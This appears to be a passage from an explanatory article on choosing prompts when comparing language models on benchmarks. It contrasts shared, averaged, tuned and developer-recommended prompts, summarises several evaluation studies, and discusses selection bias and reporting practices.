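| Shared prompt | s(m, p₀), with the same p₀ for every model | Which model does best with exactly these instructions? |
| Average over prompts | The mean of s(m, p) over a published set of prompts | Which model copes best with the different ways people word the task? |
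| Best prompt with equal effort | s(m, p*), where p* is the best prompt that a search of fixed size finds for model m | Which model can do best once someone has tuned the prompt? |
| Recommended settings | s(m, r), where r is the set-up that model m's developer recommends | Which model does best when people use it as its developer advises? |

In this invented example, two models answer the same items with three prompts:

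| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 78 | 60 | 60 | 66 | 78 |
| Model B | 70 | 71 | 69 | 70 | 71 |

Model A leads by 8 points when both models get prompt 1, but B leads by 11 when both get prompt 2. B wins by 4 points on average, but A wins by 78 to 71 if each model gets its best prompt. The result under recommended settings depends on what the developers advise. A wins by the same 7 points if each developer recommends its own model's best prompt, but B wins by at least 9 if A's developer recommends prompt 3.

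These results are consistent with one another because A is better for someone who will find prompt 1 and keep using it, while B is better for someone who can't predict how users will word their requests.

The best-prompt standard also needs a stated amount of effort, because equal effort can favour either model depending on the amount. If the evaluator tries one randomly chosen prompt per model, the expected scores are 66 for A and 70 for B. With two different prompts per model, the better score averages 72 for A and 70.7 for B. With all three, the best scores are 78 for A and 71 for B.

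### Arguments for and against each standard

The HELM project gives models the same simple prompt partly on principle. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) reports that HELM's makers wanted to steer development "towards generic language interfaces" that don't need "model-specific incantations". On this view, needing special wording to do well is a defect that a benchmark should expose. The objection is that the shared prompt may itself be the special wording for one of the models, as prompt 1 is for model A.

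Averaging makes the result less dependent on any one wording, and it lets the evaluator report how much each model's score varies. But the average depends on which prompts are in the set. In the example, A would overtake B if more than five-ninths of the prompts worked like prompt 1 and the rest worked like prompts 2 and 3. Someone could cause this by adding paraphrases of prompt 1. The average also doesn't match the situation of many businesses, which write one prompt and use it for every request.

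Businesses that deploy models have good reason to compare them using the best prompt found for each, because they can tune a prompt before launch and a score from a careless prompt is of little use to them. Evaluators who want to know the most a model can do, including anything dangerous, have a similar reason. However, the score then depends on the search for prompts as well as on the model. Putting equal effort into each search could mean trying the same number of prompts, spending the same amount of money or using the same hours of an engineer's time, and these can give different results when one model costs ten times as much per reply as another.

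Using each developer's recommended settings avoids handicapping a model with a set-up its developer warns against, such as greedy decoding for a model that repeats itself under it. It also comes closest to what customers get when they follow the developer's instructions. But developers can choose their recommendations with benchmarks in mind, and one may recommend far more reasoning per question than another. Many don't recommend a prompt for the task, so the evaluator still has to write one.

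### Measuring performance over many prompts

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, argued that evaluators should choose a measure to suit its purpose. They tested 20 models, now long out of date, on 39 tasks. For most tasks they had a language model write paraphrases of the instructions, and after checking by hand they kept an average of 240 per task on one benchmark and 175 on another. They proposed the average score for developers presenting a new model and the maximum for people building a particular application. For a platform with many uses, they proposed a combined score:

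$$\text{combined} = \big(1 - (\text{max} - \text{average})\big)\times \text{max}$$

The term in brackets lowers the score of a model whose best result is far above its average. In the invented example, A scores (1 − 0.12) × 0.78 = 0.686 and B scores (1 − 0.01) × 0.71 = 0.703, so B ranks higher even though its best result is lower.

The measures gave very different results on some real tasks. On one about rhyming words, Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B shared first place with a maximum of 74%, but their averages were only 17% and 15%. Some of that drop may come from replies the marking script couldn't parse. For most tasks, the three models that did best with the benchmark's original instructions were not the top three by average or by maximum.

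Mizrahi and colleagues also checked the automatic paraphrases by hand. About 10% on one benchmark and 16% on the other were faulty, but removing them barely changed the model rankings. Evaluators can therefore produce a large set of prompts with little manual work, though running every model on all of them takes a lot of compute.

Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, reduce that expense with a method called PromptEval. Picture a table for one model, with a row for each prompt and a column for each item. A full evaluation fills every cell with a 1 or a 0. PromptEval fills a small share of the cells, spread evenly over the rows and columns, and estimates the rest. Its simplest version gives each prompt i a quality θᵢ and each item j a difficulty βⱼ, and assumes that

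$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}}$$

A prompt with quality 1 would have a 73% chance of producing a correct answer to an item of difficulty 0, and a 27% chance on an item of difficulty 2. The program finds the quality and difficulty values that best fit the observed answers, uses them to predict the missing cells, and averages each row.

PromptEval's estimates are much better than averages of only the observed answers. If 200 answers are split evenly among 100 prompts, each prompt has two, so its raw score can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. PromptEval also accounts for how hard those two items were. More complex versions use the text of the prompts, so that the answers for one prompt also affect the estimates for similar prompts.

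On MMLU, Maia Polo and colleagues estimated the distribution of scores over 100 prompts with about as much computation as running two prompts in full. They suggest reading the median as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th percentile as what a user without that skill might get. Estimating the extremes takes more data than estimating the median. The method assumes that a better prompt is better on every item, which fails if a wording helps with arithmetic and hurts with history. Maia Polo and colleagues leave open which prompts belong in the set.

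The full results for 15 open models show that averaging over subjects can hide the effect of the prompt. Llama-3-70B-Instruct ranked first on MMLU overall with each of the 100 prompts. Within a single subject, however, most models' scores differed by around 10 points on average between their best and worst prompts. A hospital choosing a model by its score on the medical questions alone would have much more reason to worry about the prompt's wording.

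### Why the best of many prompts looks too good

The prompt with the highest score tends to owe that score partly to luck, as Messing's formula for reporting the best of several configurations implies. Suppose 20 prompts all have a true accuracy of 60%, and the evaluator tests each on 100 items. The standard error is 4.9 points, and the highest of 20 independent normal errors is on average 1.87 standard errors above zero. The winning prompt would therefore score about 69% on average, although it is no better than the others. Testing every prompt on the same items reduces this inflation, because an easy set of items raises all the scores together and doesn't help one prompt beat another.

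Usually the prompts do differ somewhat. If their true accuracies have a standard deviation of τ and the errors have a standard deviation of ν, then on average only a share

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\nu^2}$$

of the winner's lead over the average prompt is real. With τ at 2 points and ν at 4, that share is a fifth. The best of 20 prompts would appear to be about 8.3 points above average, but the real advantage would be about 1.7.

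Choosing and scoring prompts on the same items inflates some models' scores more than others. A model that gives the same answers whatever the prompt gets no inflation, while one whose answers change easily gives the search more chances to find a lucky score. The comparison therefore favours the less stable model.

Held-out items remove this bias. The evaluator chooses the prompt on one set of items and reports its score on another, so luck on the first set doesn't inflate the reported score. In the example with 20 equal prompts, the winner would average 60% on the new items. The held-out score is an unbiased estimate for the chosen prompt, though the search may have missed a better one. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend this check to developers who use the maximum score.

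One prompt in Aali and colleagues' results seems to have been chosen because of a lucky validation score. An automatic optimiser selected it for Llama 3.3 70B on MMLU-Pro using only 35 validation items, where a score near 65% has a standard error of 8 points. On the 1,000 test items, the model scored 56.5% with this prompt and 64.7% with the ordinary one.

Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, tested how often the winning prompt changes. They wrote 20 zero-shot prompts for each of two benchmarks and ranked them for three small open models, repeating the ranking on five random samples of items. With 200 items per sample, the results were:

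| Model and benchmark | Average rank correlation between samples | Different winning prompts in five samples |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, GSM8K | 0.88 | 3 |
| Mistral, MMLU | 0.60 | 5 |
| Phi, GSM8K | 0.91 | 3 |
| Phi, MMLU | 0.82 | 3 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 0.67 | 3 |
| Qwen, MMLU | 0.86 | 4 |

Prompt scores could follow a fairly similar order across samples even when the top prompt differed. Du and colleagues attribute this to prompts with nearly equal scores. Choosing the wrong one of these lowers accuracy only slightly, so a change in the top prompt is a bigger problem for someone who claims to have found the best prompt than for someone who reports the chosen prompt's held-out score.

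They also propose choosing prompts by a more cautious measure, the average score minus a penalty for how much it varies between samples. The evidence for it is weak. In the 18 combinations of model, benchmark and sample size, prompts chosen this way did better on the remaining sample in six cases, worse in four and equally well in eight.

### Tests of tuning a prompt for each model

*Optimization before Evaluation* (Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues, 2026) found that tuning the prompt for each model changed the rankings considerably. The study tested five unnamed models from 2024 on three public benchmarks and five tasks from the software company SAP. For each model, a program repeatedly revised the instructions using changes suggested by GPT-4o, and kept a revision only if it raised the score on separate validation items.

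The models' rankings before and after tuning were compared with Kendall's tau, which, ignoring ties, is the share of model pairs that stay in the same order minus the share that swap. Tau averaged 0.23 over the eight tasks, so only about 62% of pairs kept their order. It was 0.95 on a task that sorted users' requests into three categories, but −0.40 on one where the model acted as a product consultant, meaning that most pairs swapped. On GSM8K, an open model with 8 billion parameters moved into first place after tuning.

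Some of these changes in ranking may be noise, because Sadjoli and colleagues ran the optimiser only once per model and task, and a difference of a few correct answers can reverse the order of two models with similar scores. They also didn't test reasoning models.

Aali and colleagues re-evaluated six models on seven HELM benchmarks, four of them medical. They compared HELM's ordinary zero-shot prompt with four alternatives: a restructured version of it, the same with a request for step-by-step reasoning, and two automatic optimisers that added up to three solved examples. Their main finding is that rankings changed on five of the seven benchmarks when each model got its best prompt. The averages over all seven are less dramatic:

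| Model | HELM's prompt | Shared step-by-step prompt | Best of the five methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 Mini | 70.9% | 72.7% | 73.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8% | 69.4% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4% | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 61.0% | 65.7% | 65.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2% | 64.0% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8% | 59.0% | 60.4% |

The models rank in the same overall order in all three columns. The step-by-step prompt, which is zero-shot and the same for every model, brings each model within 1.4 points of its best result. For these models, replacing a poor shared prompt with a better one helped nearly as much as tuning could.

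Switching from HELM's prompt to each model's best method matters more on some benchmarks than on others. On MMLU-Pro, o3 Mini went from 0.8 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 2.2 behind, with both gaps well within the margins of error. On GSM8K, GPT-4o went from 3 points behind Gemini 2.0 Flash to 6.5 ahead, which is hard to explain by chance. On a test of medical calculations, o3 Mini went from 13 points ahead of Claude to 0.6 behind. The final gap means little, but losing a 13-point lead matters a great deal. Aali and colleagues also picked each model's best method by its score on the test items, which slightly inflates the best results.

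Cost is a weaker objection to tuning prompts than it used to be, since the most expensive optimisation run reported cost less than $10. The tuned prompts are still more expensive to use, because their solved examples add about 1,800 tokens to each question, compared with 164 for the step-by-step prompt.

Tuning the prompts for only some of the models makes a comparison misleading. Aali and colleagues raised Qwen3 4B's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 65.4% to 78.8%, slightly above the 78.4% that HELM's public leaderboard lists for the much larger DeepSeek-R1. But they didn't tune DeepSeek-R1's prompt, so the scores don't show which model follows instructions better.

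### Equal treatment and equal opportunity

Psychologists have long had to compare minds that can't all take the same test. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies one of their basic distinctions to machines. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when tested. For example, babies stare longer at an object floating in the air than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expect unsupported objects to fall. They still drop their toys, as if they knew nothing about gravity, because they have poor control of their hands.

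Removing an obstacle can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees can't produce the sounds of English, so researchers taught American Sign Language to one of them instead. He learned some signs and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which made it more reasonable to conclude that he lacked the ability.

Firestone's reasoning about comparing people with machines, mainly at recognising images, also applies to comparing two language models. If a weaker model fails with the shared prompt, the evaluator can try asking for the same knowledge in an easier format. If the gap closes, the original format probably caused it. If the gap remains after several such attempts, the model more likely lacks the knowledge.

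Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested whether a shared format holds back weaker models more than strong ones. They define a task demand as a difficulty unrelated to the ability being tested. For example, putting a sum in a story adds a task demand, whereas using larger numbers makes the arithmetic itself harder. They gave 13 open base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters two versions of the same tests. In one test, the models had to predict the last word of a passage. For the low-demand version, they measured the word's probability straight after the passage. For the high-demand version, they first asked the model, "What word is most likely to come next in the following text?"

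The high-demand versions usually lowered performance, and the loss tended to be greater for smaller models. For most of the tests, Hu and Frank measured the loss in log-odds, where an accuracy of a becomes

$$\log\frac{a}{1-a}$$

Percentage points can exaggerate how much more one model's score drops than another's. A drop from 60% to 40% is twice as large in points as a drop from 90% to 80%, but both are about 0.81 in log-odds.

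Hu and Frank found a statistically significant difference between small and large models in three of the four areas they tested: predicting words, reasoning by analogy and, more narrowly (p = 0.046), judging grammar. The difference was not significant for puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, and the Pythia family of models mostly didn't show it. In a separate test, Hu and Frank followed a single model through its training and found that the low-demand versions revealed its abilities earlier.

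Giving every model the same prompt can still put some models at a disadvantage. If a small model fails on a demanding prompt, it may have misunderstood the question rather than lacked the knowledge being tested. The evidence for this comes from base models, and the gap may be smaller for conversational models, which have been trained to follow instructions. Weaker models also don't always suffer more from a bad prompt. Ismithdeen and colleagues found that the two proprietary models in their study were more sensitive to the prompt than the open ones.

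Aali and colleagues' results fit the pattern only loosely. Their smallest model, Qwen3 4B, gained the most from better prompts and o3 Mini gained the least, whether gains are measured in points or log-odds. But o3 Mini is a reasoning model, so asking it to reason step by step added little, regardless of its size.

Whether a task demand is unfair depends on the purpose of the test. A linguist who wants to know if a model has learned English grammar should remove as many demands as possible. A company whose customers will type ordinary questions needs a model that understands them, and a test that removes the need to understand them would overstate the smaller model's ability.

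Giving every model an equal opportunity also doesn't guarantee that a benchmark measures what its name suggests. Desai and colleagues found that the rankings of 53 models by accuracy on BBQ resembled their rankings on reasoning benchmarks more than those on other tests of bias. A fair comparison of BBQ accuracy could therefore mostly show which models reason well.

### Agent software and official guidance

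Evaluators face the same choice when a model works as an agent, using tools over many steps. Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent usually sufficient for comparing models, but recommends leading products such as Anthropic's Claude Code for finding out how much the best systems can do. Using a standard scaffold is like giving every model the same prompt, while using the products is closer to running each model with its recommended settings. A comparison between two products measures their tools and instructions as well as their models, so a buyer may learn which product to use but not which model is better.

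Epoch AI warns against customising the harness for each model, because evaluators may keep adjusting it until the benchmark score rises. The same problem arises when evaluators choose a prompt that scores well by chance, but a harness has more parts to adjust. Keeping some tasks for a final test would reduce the problem, though agent benchmarks are often small and expensive to run.

Official guidance on these choices is recent and voluntary. In early 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, asked for comments on draft practices for automated benchmark evaluations. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". The NAAIMES guidance from July 2026 advises on when to standardise prompts, but it doesn't cover how to interpret the results, and it leaves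 the evaluation of agents to other documents, including the NIST draft.

A separate NIST publication recommends a statistical model, related to the one in PromptEval, that estimates each item's difficulty and how much of the variation in scores comes from each source. NIST tried it on 22 leading AI models and three benchmarks, and found that it often measured the uncertainty in a score more precisely than current methods.

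Aali and colleagues want public leaderboards to show scores under several prompts, and they warn that evaluators may tune prompts to win unless they report how much searching they did. What readers need to know depends on the standard:

| Standard | What the evaluator should publish |
|---|---|
| Shared prompt | The exact text, and whether the evaluator chose it before seeing any results |
| Average over prompts | Every prompt in the set, how the evaluator collected them, and each model's spread |
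| Best prompt with equal effort | The search method, the number of prompts tried for each model, and which items served for choosing and which for the final score |
| Recommended settings | Where and when the developer published them, and the cost per question |
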